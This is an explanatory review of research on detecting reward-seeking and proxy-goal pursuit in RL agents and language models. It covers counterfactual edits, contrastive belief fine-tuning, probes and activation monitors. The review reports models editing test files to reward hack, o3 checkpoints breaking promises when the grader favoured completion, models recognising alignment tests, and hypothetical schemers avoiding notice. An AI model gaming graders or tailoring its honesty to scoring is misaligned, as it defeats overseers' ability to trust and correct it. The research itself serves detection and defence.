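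However, these figures come from six detectors that don't calculate $G$. One compares the agent's reward with its performance on the true objective, for example, and another looks for unusual sequences of actions. Shihab and colleagues had already published the same two percentages in 2025, for the same number of episodes and without any counterfactual edits. The reinforcement learning result is therefore not evidence that the edits work.

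The paper reports 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall on 1,200 language model answers. These match its results for one task, summarisation with GPT-4 as the judge. Other tables give overall figures of 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall. These figures are for a system that combines the edits with two other detectors, one of which tracks whether the judge still agrees with human ratings.

Removing the edits from this system lowered its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694. What the paper calls probe-based detection scored 0.651, but the paper doesn't describe the probe, so we can't infer much about how well a carefully built activation probe would do. The system still scored 0.709 with three kinds of edit that the researchers had not used in development, such as reordering sentences.

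The edits are much worse at catching gaming that doesn't depend on format. On their own they caught 76.4% of format-dependent cases, but only 14.2% of confident false statements and 11.7% of answers that simply agreed with the user. The last figure matters most for attraction to approval, because reformatting a flattering answer doesn't make it less flattering. The full system caught 70.8% of the answers that simply agreed with the user, mainly by comparing the judge's scores with human ratings.

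The Evaluator Stress Test detects gaming that is already present in an agent's outputs, not a latent attraction to a proxy goal. Its recall is the fraction of gamed episodes or answers it detects. This differs from the fraction of agents it would catch, because one agent can produce many gamed episodes, and an agent with a strong latent attraction may produce none during testing.

### When an edit breaks the task

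An edit can make a task impossible or change what counts as success, so the tester should check that another capable player can still succeed after it. ReCCoVER makes this check with policies trained on different features. Delfosse and colleagues retrained their Pong agents without any information about the opponent, and these agents could play both the ordinary game and the version with the invisible opponent.

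Blüml and colleagues tested more than 120 people on 15 Atari games, including Pong with the frozen opponent, and average scores rose in 13 of the games after the edit. Participants always played the edited version last, so practice may explain some of the gain, but the edited games were clearly still playable.

A tester who edits text needs rules for rejecting bad edits. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models to depend less on shortcuts, discards edits that are empty, identical to the original or too different from it in wording. Where numbers matter, it also discards edits that change them. If no valid edit remains, it records a shortcut sensitivity of zero. This avoids an unfair penalty in training, but in a test it would suggest that the shortcut had no effect when this had not been checked, so a tester should record such a case as untested.

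### When the edit itself looks strange

An agent may fail because it has never seen anything like the edited situation. When Blüml and colleagues turned the player's paddle and the ball red in the game Breakout, the PPO agent's score fell from 391 to 4. This was more likely because the agent no longer recognised the ball than because it had been pursuing the ball's original colour as a goal. The agent still scored 413 when they turned all the blocks red.

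These colour results weaken the claim that a fall in score on an easier game shows reliance on a shortcut. People's success on the same edit doesn't establish that the agent relied on a shortcut, since people recognise a red ball immediately. ReCCoVER has a similar problem because it selects unfamiliar situations. With the setting Gajcin and Dusparic used, ReCCoVER accepted an edited state only if the agent had visited it at most once in the recorded episodes.

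An agent may fail after an edit because the edited input is unfamiliar. The tester can check for this with a placebo edit, which changes an irrelevant feature by about as much as the real edit changes the suspected one. If both edits cause the same failure, unfamiliarity is the likely cause. Predicting the specific mistake in advance also helps. If the tester freezes the opponent's paddle in Pong, an agent that relies on that paddle should move its own towards the same height, while a confused agent would not be expected to make that error. Freezing the opponent is a better edit than hiding it because the picture still contains only familiar objects.

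### When two features cannot be separated

Some features are so closely linked that editing one also changes the other. For example, the tester can't remove the yellow line's colour without also changing its brightness in the red or the green grid. The tester can then only show that the agent is attracted to the combination. Before running the agent, the tester should measure both features in all the edited situations. If they still rise and fall together, the edits haven't separated them.

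Deliberate action may separate features that always occur together in ordinary data. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, give the example of a rooster that crows before every sunrise. Observing more mornings from the same place won't show whether the crowing causes the sunrise, but moving out of earshot will. One of their methods rewards an agent for driving one feature to its highest value while another is at its lowest. In a small grid world, their approach produced more accurate causal models than data from random behaviour did. They studied the environment rather than an agent's goals, but a tester could use the same kind of search to find situations where a goal and a proxy diverge. If good work and the grader's approval are hard to separate in a language model's task, the tester can instead edit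 what the model believes its grader rewards.

### When redundant cues hide each other

An agent may respond to either of two cues, so removing one has no visible effect while the other remains. In the following invented example, a dish and a lamp marked the same place in training, and the tester counts how often the agent goes there in 100 runs.

| | Lamp present | Lamp removed |
|---|---|---|
| Dish present | 90 | 88 |
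| Dish removed | 89 | 12 |

Removing both the dish and the lamp changes 78 runs, but removing only the dish changes 1 and removing only the lamp changes 2. Someone who tried only the single removals would conclude that neither cue mattered. The main effects would also be misleading, since each is an average of almost no effect and a very large one. The strong interaction, about −75 points, shows that each cue can replace the other.

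With ten suspected cues, a full factorial design would need 1,024 versions of each situation. A smaller design uses 22. The tester runs the situation with all ten cues, with none, with each cue removed in turn from the full set, and with each cue present alone. The single-cue versions show which cues are enough to make the agent pursue the proxy, and the versions missing one cue show which are necessary. This design can still miss effects that depend on more complicated combinations of cues.

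This problem makes the IMPALA agent's small loss in Pong ambiguous. The agent may ignore the opponent's paddle, or it may use the paddle when it can and switch to the ball when the two disagree. A tester could hide the ball and leave the opponent moving normally. If the agent still returned most shots, it would have to be using the opponent's paddle.

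## Changing what a language model believes its grader rewards

It is hard to tell whether a model pursues the intended aim or the grader's approval, because both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. New tasks don't help if the model can predict how the grader will score them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they trained copies of a model on invented documents about the grader's preferences and measured how far each copy's behaviour followed the preferences described.

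Reward-seeking here means the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be the program that scores training, a program that scores a test, or a monitor that checks the model in use. A model can earn a high reward without being a reward-seeker. For example, it might skip difficult unit tests out of habit, without representing a grader at all. A model may also seek reward in programming tasks but not in conversation, so each result applies only to the kind of task tested.

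### Why a statement in the prompt was not enough

The easiest way to change a model's beliefs is to tell it something in the prompt. The researchers tried this on short programming tasks by adding a note that one party, such as the grader, rewarded one coding style and another party rewarded the opposite. They then swapped which style each party was said to reward. When they also told a model to favour one party above all others, it used the style that party was said to reward, so the test could detect a strong preference.

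However, the test could not rank models. Two checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3 both leaned towards the grader, but the late one leaned no further than the early one, and in many comparisons it leaned less. GPT-5.5 leaned clearly towards the grader when the note was in the developer's message but only weakly when it was in the user's. Some models also recognised the conflict as a test. In one transcript, the model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that choice, so a reward-seeking model could have passed the test.

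### Instilling the belief with documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning gives a model the belief through training instead of through its prompt. The tester trains the model on invented articles, memos and transcripts written as though a claim were true, then gives it an ordinary task that doesn't mention the claim.

Højmark and colleagues chose three matters of Python style that don't affect whether a program works. A programmer can build a list with a compact expression (a list comprehension) or an explicit loop, put text in single or double quotes, and handle errors gracefully or let the program stop. The researchers invented preferences on these matters for four parties: the grader in OpenAI's training, the worldwide community of people who program with language models, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law. EU law was a control, since a fictional regulation on coding style should have little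 influence on a model.

For each party and preference, the researchers described a world in which the party held that preference. A language model extracted separate facts from the description and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, totaling about 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). One document, a screencast script, claimed that solutions with list comprehensions passed the graders' quality checks 96% of the time. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI system complying, because a model could simply have imitated such examples.

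The researchers also left out two parts of the usual recipe, a tag at the start of each document and a share of ordinary text. In early trials, models trained with the usual recipe could state the new belief when asked but often failed to use it while programming.

### Why two opposite beliefs are better than one

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, at first instilled one belief at a time, which gave misleading results. They took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents about an EU law that favoured list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and it used comprehensions. The researchers call this belief transfer. A model that aims only to help its users could likewise infer that they want whatever the grader rewards. The researchers add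 that training on the documents might simply bring comprehensions to mind more often.

The solution was to set the grader against another party and train two copies of the model. The first copy learns that the grader prefers a feature $f$ while the other party prefers its opposite. The second copy learns the reverse. Let $p_1$ be the share of the first copy's valid programs that contain $f$, and $p_2$ the same share for the second copy. The score, called the contrastive gap, is

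$$p_1-p_2.$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. In the invented example below, users are the other party, and each model wrote comprehensions 60% of the time before training on the documents.

| Model | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Change in the first copy alone | Contrastive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
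| Follows the grader | 80% | 40% | +20 points | +40 points |
| Uses whatever the documents discuss most vividly | 80% | 80% | +20 points | 0 |
| Follows the users | 40% | 80% | −20 points | −40 points |

A tester with only the first copy couldn't tell the first two models apart. The second copy separates them, because a general effect of the documents raises the rate in both copies and cancels out when the tester compares them. Using opposite beliefs also helps when a model starts near one extreme. If it already writes comprehensions 97% of the time, a belief that favours them can hardly raise the rate, but the opposite belief can lower it.

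A change from 95% to 99% is small in percentage points, although it cuts the exceptions by four fifths. The researchers therefore usually report the gap in log-odds, where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. They estimate each rate as $(k+1)/(n+2)$ for $k$ programs with the feature out of $n$, which avoids infinite values at 0% and 100%. Suppose the grader-following model wrote 300 programs in each condition, 240 of them with comprehensions in the first and 120 in the second. The score is then

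$$\Delta_f=\ln\frac{241}{61}-\ln\frac{121}{181}\approx1.37+0.40\approx1.78.$$

The odds of a comprehension are about 5.9 times as high when the grader is the one who prefers it.

The contrast can still be biased. If the documents about the grader are more convincing than those about users, even a model with no preference between the two will side with the grader. The researchers matched the documents' number, total length and tone but acknowledge that hidden differences could remain. Comparing two models trained on the same documents is therefore more reliable than using a single model's score.

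### Scores for models with known preferences

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version followed the preferences of the party it had been trained to please. For example, when the documents gave the grader and users opposing preferences, the version trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 percentage points in its use of comprehensions.

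The method did worse on the user-pleasing version. On three other sets of programming tasks, that version's average score against the grader was slightly on the grader's side. The researchers attribute this to how the version was trained, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and more varied training data had reduced the problem in earlier trials. They also note that the version scored closer to the users' side than the original model did on all four sets. But a tester with only the finished model could not make that comparison and would have reached the wrong conclusion on three of the four sets.

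Another check used models from outside the project. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks scored by unit tests. Both learned to cheat by editing the test files. The table gives their gaps in the use of comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the grader's three opponents.

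| Model | Gap before training to reward-hack | Gap after it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood Research had separately reported that gpt-oss-120b developed a stronger tendency to reward hack than Kimi K2.5, which is consistent with the scores. The documents also never mentioned the exploits that the models had learned. If the models had learned only to edit test files, a new belief about list comprehensions should not have affected them so much. The rise from 33 to 86 points is for one feature on one set of tasks. Scores generally rose on the other sets too, with exceptions for Kimi K2.5.

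### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two directions. They gave the copies 14 sets of programming tasks and, for this measurement, scored only the style of the code. Ten of the sets also involved a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report.

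On average, the checkpoints sided more with the grader as training went on. For each of the grader's three opponents, the estimated probability that the gap had grown between the first and last checkpoints rounded to 1.000. Scores changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, so the late checkpoint had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

The trend varied between tasks. On short Python tasks, the probability of an increase was 1.000 for all three opponents. When the grader faced users in a set of ethical dilemmas, it was 0.171, which suggests a decrease. These probabilities account for the limited number of programs but not for differences between fine-tuning runs, since the researchers trained each copy only once. In an earlier trial, they ran one setting five times on a smaller model, and the final rates stayed within 4 percentage points of each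 other. Any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably differ more.

Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for the task.

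| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents had not made it dishonest. It usually broke the promise, and mostly stopped when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This is still a bad sign for a developer, because the model's honesty depended on what it believed about scoring. In a second test, where the model had to falsify a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

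The honesty documents described situations much like the promise test, so a model could match them to the task more easily than it could match a memo about quotation marks. The experiment also compared only the grader and the leadership. Comparing users with the leadership, for example, would have shown whether the late checkpoint had become more responsive to any party's view of honesty, not just the grader's.

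### Whether the fine-tuning creates the effect

Højmark and colleagues draw a conclusion about the original model from tests on fine-tuned copies, assuming that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. They did not compare the original and fine-tuned models on a broad range of unrelated prompts, and some of their results show other changes. For the early o3 checkpoint, both sets of honesty documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

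The fine-tuning also weakened some of the preferences it was supposed to reveal. The three models trained to please a particular party chose that party's preference in 67% to 72% of held-out conflicts before the fine-tuning, but in only 37% to 46% after it. They still chose it about three times as often as either of the other two parties' preferences. After the fine-tuning, the reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b edited test files only 2% of the time, no more often than the unmodified model. It still got an impossible test to pass 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the unmodified model. This kind of damage would tend to hide reward-seeking rather than create it, so a small gap is weak evidence that a model doesn't seek reward.

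A false increase could arise if later checkpoints responded differently to the same documents. The researchers checked several versions of this explanation:

- **Longer reasoning.** The late checkpoint still had the larger gap when the researchers compared answers with similar amounts of reasoning.
- **Better memory.** All the checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly when asked directly, and their recall of the other parties' preferences did not change systematically.
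- **More believable documents about the grader.** Asked to rate the documents' realism on a 20-point scale, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings than the early one for all four parties. The researchers consider this weak evidence, since such ratings may not reflect what a model absorbs in training.
- **Suspicion.** In about 80,000 transcripts, the researchers found only one in which a model wondered whether the implanted information was false. A model could also have had doubts without writing them down.

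Another possible explanation is that the late checkpoint's reasoning referred to the documents more often. On the ten tasks with a moral conflict, its reasoning mentioned a preference from the documents in roughly 11% of the longest answers, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The overall increase remained, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each opponent. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of these ten tasks, and none on several.

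The filter also passed answers that recalled only one party's preference, as long as they didn't mix the two parties up. o3's reasoning hardly ever mentioned any party except the grader, so in many of the answers that passed, the model had probably recalled what the grader wanted but not that someone else wanted the opposite. A model unaware of the conflict could have assumed that everyone preferred the grader's style, which is the same belief transfer that the two-sided design was meant to prevent.

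But the grader may come to mind first *because* the model seeks its approval. The leadership-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b recalled the leadership's preference almost perfectly, but recalled EU law's only 27% of the time. When trained on the EU documents alone, it recalled EU law's preference 100% of the time. The model could therefore learn that preference, but a competing one from the party it favoured apparently displaced it.

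A better control would be something as closely tied to programming as the grader but with no role in reward. Højmark and colleagues suggest PEP 8, Python's official style guide, but have not run the test. PEP 8 would serve the same purpose as the matched neutral object in a distractor probe. If the late checkpoint followed PEP 8 as readily as it followed the grader, the results would suggest that the model had become more attentive to coding standards.

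*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* provides independent evidence from an experiment without fine-tuning. Researchers gave o3 checkpoints an instruction and a hint that breaking it with an odd number would earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one. It did not follow the hint when the researchers renamed the reward "cost" or "loss", so it was not just copying any number that stood out. It sometimes followed the hint even after the researchers said they didn't want this. OpenAI also found that, during the same kind of training, o3 came to reason more about grading and oversight in both games and tests.

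These findings make it less likely that the document training created the whole trend. Still, the prompt-based versions of Højmark and colleagues' test showed no such increase, and five further prompt-based tests showed no consistent direction. The researchers attribute these results to models recognising the tests, and they prefer the document method partly because it produced the increase they had expected. That is a weak reason to trust the method, and the results for models with known preferences support it better.

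The o3 results come from a single training run and do not describe the released model. In the toy environment, the production version of o3, which had received safety training, followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint did. In the discussion below that post, one of the researchers argues that safety training had not fully removed the tendency, and that part of the improvement came from the model recognising alignment tests.

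### Different motives with the same score

A large gap shows that a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, but not why. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* summarises the behavioural selection model, a framework that sets out the possible motives. The framework assumes that training strengthens whatever patterns of thought lead to the behaviour that training selects. A motive is "fit" to the extent that acting on it helps the motive keep its influence over the model's behaviour in deployment.

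Three kinds of motive can be about equally fit. Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to selection, such as reward. Schemers want influence in deployment because it serves some further goal. The third kind is a patchwork of narrower habits that together happen to score well. Selection on behaviour alone can't distinguish between them, so the outcome depends on other factors, such as simplicity. Redwood Research argues that a schemer's reasoning about its further goal might fade if training never required it, leaving a fitness-seeker.

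The contrastive test should separate most patchworks from the other two families, because a new belief about quotation marks would not change a habit such as skipping hard tests. The test can't separate the motives in the table below from one another. The table draws on Redwood Research's account.

| What the model wants | Why it sides with the grader | What could set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the current episode, for its own sake | The grader awards the reward | It accepts a credible offer of maximum reward, even if developers will then retrain it |
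| The reward that follows each single action | With one score at the end, this equals the reward for the episode | When actions earn separate rewards, each action serves only its own |
| Influence in deployment | Good scores keep it in use | It turns down the offer to avoid being replaced |
| A long-term goal | Good scores keep it in use, which serves the goal | It also turns down the offer, and may later seek lasting power |
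| To be helpful, but it assumes that users want whatever is rewarded | It takes the grader's view as a guide to the user's | It behaves better once convinced that the user wants something else |

The last motive is a learned deference to evaluators. Documents about users in general may not rule it out, because a model could accept that most programmers like loops and still think that its current user wants code that passes the grader. A tester could check this by having the user state a preference directly, although the model might then recognise that it is being tested.

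In what Redwood Research calls an honest test, developers truthfully offer a model control over its own weights and training inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about current reward should do so, but it may not trust the offer. If developers train it to refuse, it may just learn to disbelieve such offers.

Researchers disagree about how much o3's behaviour reveals. In the discussion of the toy environment, one commenter argues that following such an obvious hint suggests a model that wants immediate reward, because a schemer would not expose itself for so little gain. One of the researchers replies that a schemer could reasonably expect such a small offence not to lead to serious retraining. The late checkpoint's reasoning doesn't settle the matter, because it contains so much speculation about what the testers wanted that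 it could support nearly any interpretation.

An agent's motive matters most when the grader is absent. Some reward-seekers might always act as though they were still in training. According to Redwood Research, others would want reward less once they believed they were in deployment, and their remaining motives, good or bad, would then guide their behaviour. The contrastive gap can't distinguish these cases because it measures behaviour in tasks that resemble training.

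Højmark and colleagues suggest monitoring the gap during training as an early warning of reward hacking. If developers also trained models to reduce the gap, they could lose that warning. Redwood Research expects that repeatedly removing models that visibly seek reward could favour models whose goal is to stay in use and which therefore avoid being noticed.

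## Reading the pull from internal states

The contrastive test detects reward-seeking only if the model acts on its new beliefs in the tasks the tester chose. A tester with access to the network can also examine its internal activity, where a pull might leave traces before it changes any behaviour. This activity is easy to overinterpret. An agent has to detect a dish to walk around it, so a representation of the dish doesn't mean the agent is attracted to it.

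The tester therefore needs to find out, in order, whether the network represents the proxy, whether that representation drives the agent's behaviour, and whether reading it reveals anything that a behavioural test would have missed.

### Probes, steering and ablation

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations, which we can write as a vector $h$. The usual activation probe is a linear classifier, which estimates the probability that the input has some property:

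$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b).$$

The tester records $h$ for many inputs with known labels, fits $w$ and $b$ on some of them, and checks the probe on the rest. A simpler method takes the average activations for inputs with the property and subtracts the average for inputs without it. This gives a vector $v$ that points in the direction the activations shift when the property is present.

A successful probe answers only the first question. To answer the second, the tester changes the activations while the network is running. Steering adds a multiple of the vector, and ablation removes whatever part of the activations lies along it:

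$$h_{\text{steered}}=h+\alpha v,\qquad h_{\text{ablated}}=h-\frac{v\cdot h}{\lVert v\rVert^{2}}\,v.$$

For example, if $h=(3,4)$ and $v=(1,1)$, then $v\cdot h=7$ and $\lVert v\rVert^2=2$. Ablation subtracts 3.5 from each number and leaves $(-0.5,\,0.5)$, which has no component along $v$. The tester should repeat the change with random vectors of the same length, because any large disturbance can alter what a network does.

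Probes can be ambiguous in the same way as nominal tests. If the cheese lies on the dish in every training example, a probe meant to find the dish may be reading the position of the cheese. The training set therefore has to include examples where the two are apart. A second probe, trained on the raw input, shows how well the dish can be located without the network's processing. A third probe, trained to find a matched neutral object, shows whether the network represents the proxy better than other things.

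### Value estimates in CoinRun and Crafter

The CoinRun agent has an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates across 950 images from different stages of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

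The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, so an actor pursuing what the critic valued should have stopped there or come back. Instead, the actor went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. A tester who looked only at the critic's estimates would have learned that the coin hardly mattered, but would have identified the wrong proxy and predicted the wrong behaviour.

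Value estimates can still show which features a network has learned to connect with reward. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls. The researchers edited the situation the agent observed, left the network unchanged, and compared the critic's value estimates before and after. This method is a counterfactual edit, with the tester reading a value estimate instead of watching what the agent chooses.

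For each edit, they specified which situation should be worth more and counted how often the critic's estimates matched that ranking. The last column of the table shows how often independent random estimates would match it.

| Expected result | Critic agreed | Random estimates |
|---|---|---|
| A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 99.31% | 50% |
| A diamond plus the iron pickaxe needed to mine it is worth more than either alone or neither | 95.61% | 25% |
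| Iron plus the stone pickaxe needed to mine it is worth more than either alone or neither | 87.67% | 25% |
| A late-game inventory lowers the value of both an early scene and a late one | 89.1% | 25% |

The diamond result is informative because a critic that had only linked diamonds with reward would often have given a high value to a diamond that the agent couldn't mine. In the inventory result, the critic relies on something closer to a proxy. Each achievement gives reward only once, and the agent has no memory of which ones it has reached, so a full inventory is a good sign that little reward remains. The critic's use of this sign is reasonable and doesn't show that the agent seeks or avoids a full inventory.

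The agent also ended 69.0% of 10,000 episodes by walking into lava. This carried no penalty, whereas slowly losing health reduced the reward by 0.1 per point. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and did much better on the two hardest achievements. So it had done this because the reward made an early death worthwhile, not because it had learned an attraction to lava.

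### Changing where a small agent goes

Researchers have also changed the representations of small agents to see how their behaviour changes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese always in a 5-by-5 region in the top right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, so the strength of the corner's pull depended partly on the layout.

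The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the maze. The researchers identified 11 of them by eye that were active where the cheese was. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the activity in them with activity from another maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in only 11%.

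Raising just one of the 32,768 activations often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

The cheese was the true goal, and the results for the proxy, the top-right corner, were less clear. Mini and colleagues built a "top-right vector" from the difference in activations between a maze and a version of it whose reachable top-right point was higher. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to, possibly because the network had several routes to the same behaviour, like the agent that could use either a dish or a lamp to find a place. A tester who had only tried to remove the corner's influence might have concluded that it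 had none.

*Plans in Sokoban.* A representation can also describe what an agent is about to do. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Other probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Both kinds did far better than probes given only the picture of the board. Together, their predictions usually traced connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

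The researchers then tried to change these plans. They designed 200 levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector to the start of the long one. When they did this in the network's third layer, the agent solved 98.8% of the levels by the long route. Vectors from untrained random probes worked 27.8% of the time on average, but with a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five attempts. Some random vectors must have worked quite often, so a tester who tried only one could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

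Getting the agent to push a box along a longer route was harder. Changing the third layer worked in 80.6% of 200 other levels, but changing the first layer worked in only 56.2%, compared with 31.5% for random vectors at that layer.

These probes could reveal that an agent is heading for a proxy before it gets there. But when the proxy and the goal are in the same place, even a perfect reading of the agent's plan can't show which one it is pursuing.

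### A language model's map of a grid

Arghal and colleagues, who found that GPT-OSS-20B took detours to collect a useless key, also trained probes on the model's activations to identify what was in each square of a grid. A small nonlinear network did this with roughly 70% accuracy. On 11-by-11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps usually showed the goal close to its true position, but often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal too.

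The decoded maps can also help tell a wrong goal from a mistake. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right on the map decoded from the model's activations. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was often pursuing the goal with a faulty picture of the grid. This is plausible, but if a decoded map put the goal in the wrong place, some bad moves would also look right by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one.

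The information the researchers could read also changed as the model reasoned. The maps were 75% accurate before the written reasoning and 60% accurate after it, while a probe for the model's next move improved from 41.5% to 66.49%, compared with 25% for guessing. For plans of five moves or more, activations from before the reasoning worked better. A tester who probes at only one moment could therefore miss information that is easy to read at another.

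The researchers had less success changing the model's behaviour. They replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's chosen action only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the positions where their probes had worked had no effect. These positions carried information about the grid, but there is no evidence that it drove the model's moves.

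The study also didn't connect its two halves. The probes classified squares as agent, goal, wall, open or padding, with no category for a key. A useful follow-up would test whether the goal probe responds to the key's square, and whether it responds more strongly in runs where the model takes a detour.

### Forecasting reward hacking during training

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for signs of reward hacking before it became common. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with incomplete tests that a program could exploit in three ways, such as by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

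At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same finished programs and asked whether each one solves the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and whether there is a specific way it could pass while failing the task. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of hacked programs for which all three answers scored at least 4. These questions, which the paper calls "direct probes", are ordinary prompts and don't read the model's activations.

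The PRIME score rose about 40 training steps before hacking became frequent. It also helped predict hacking in checkpoints that still looked harmless. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with low scores hacked 5% of the time 20 steps later, while those with high scores hacked 37%. Checkpoints that were already hacking 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores reached only 25%.

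The score is a useful warning during training, but it measures an ability more than an inclination, because a careful and honest programmer could also explain how a bad program fools a test. In a comparison of smaller models, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B had the highest PRIME score, 0.82, but hacked only 48% of the time, less often than the other instruction-tuned models.

In another experiment, the researchers switched the model's reward to the complete tests when it was hacking about 40% of the time. Hacking fell to 3%, while the PRIME score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps they switched back to the incomplete tests, and hacking reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

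The rapid return of hacking is worrying for a developer who plans more training. But the model saw only the problem statements and was never told about the switch, so its 3% hacking rate just before the second switch is the best measure of how much it would have hacked if deployed then. The high PRIME score at that point showed how easily the model could relearn to hack rather than a latent pull, because the model hacked often again only after further training.

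Beigi and colleagues also built a vector for each of the three abilities. They recorded the model's activations just before it answered a question, then subtracted the average for low-scoring answers from the average for high-scoring ones. The vectors separated high scores from the rest with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 on held-out examples, and still reached 0.81 to 0.86 on types of exploit not used to build them.

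The activations gave slightly earlier warning than the answers did.

| Ability | Step at which it appeared in activations | Step at which it appeared in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a program is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining the exploit | 96 | 103 |

Asking the model to explain the exploit gave about 60 steps of warning before frequent hacking began at about step 164. Reading the activations added only 7 more, and the exact difference depends on where the researchers set the thresholds. Asking was almost as good as probing for this model, which answered the questions informatively. The probe would be more valuable for a model that hid what it knew, but the experiment didn't include one.

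The ablation result is stronger evidence that the representations matter. Removing all three vectors lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random vectors or vectors built from shuffled labels did. The model's accuracy on coding tasks without an evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. But the ablation also led to fewer programs that passed the incomplete tests and partly solved the task, and to more ordinary failures. Removing the vectors therefore didn't simply replace hacks with honest solutions, and the vectors seem to affect how the model deals with tests in general.

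### Monitors that read activations as a model works

An activation monitor checks a model while it is writing or acting. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They then trained classifiers to tell the two versions' activations apart and averaged the resulting probabilities over each answer.

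The monitors were tested on model versions that the classifiers had never seen, trained with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples. The monitors' scores generally rose with the share of hacking examples. With GPT-4o's judgements of the answers as the reference, the monitors had F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95.

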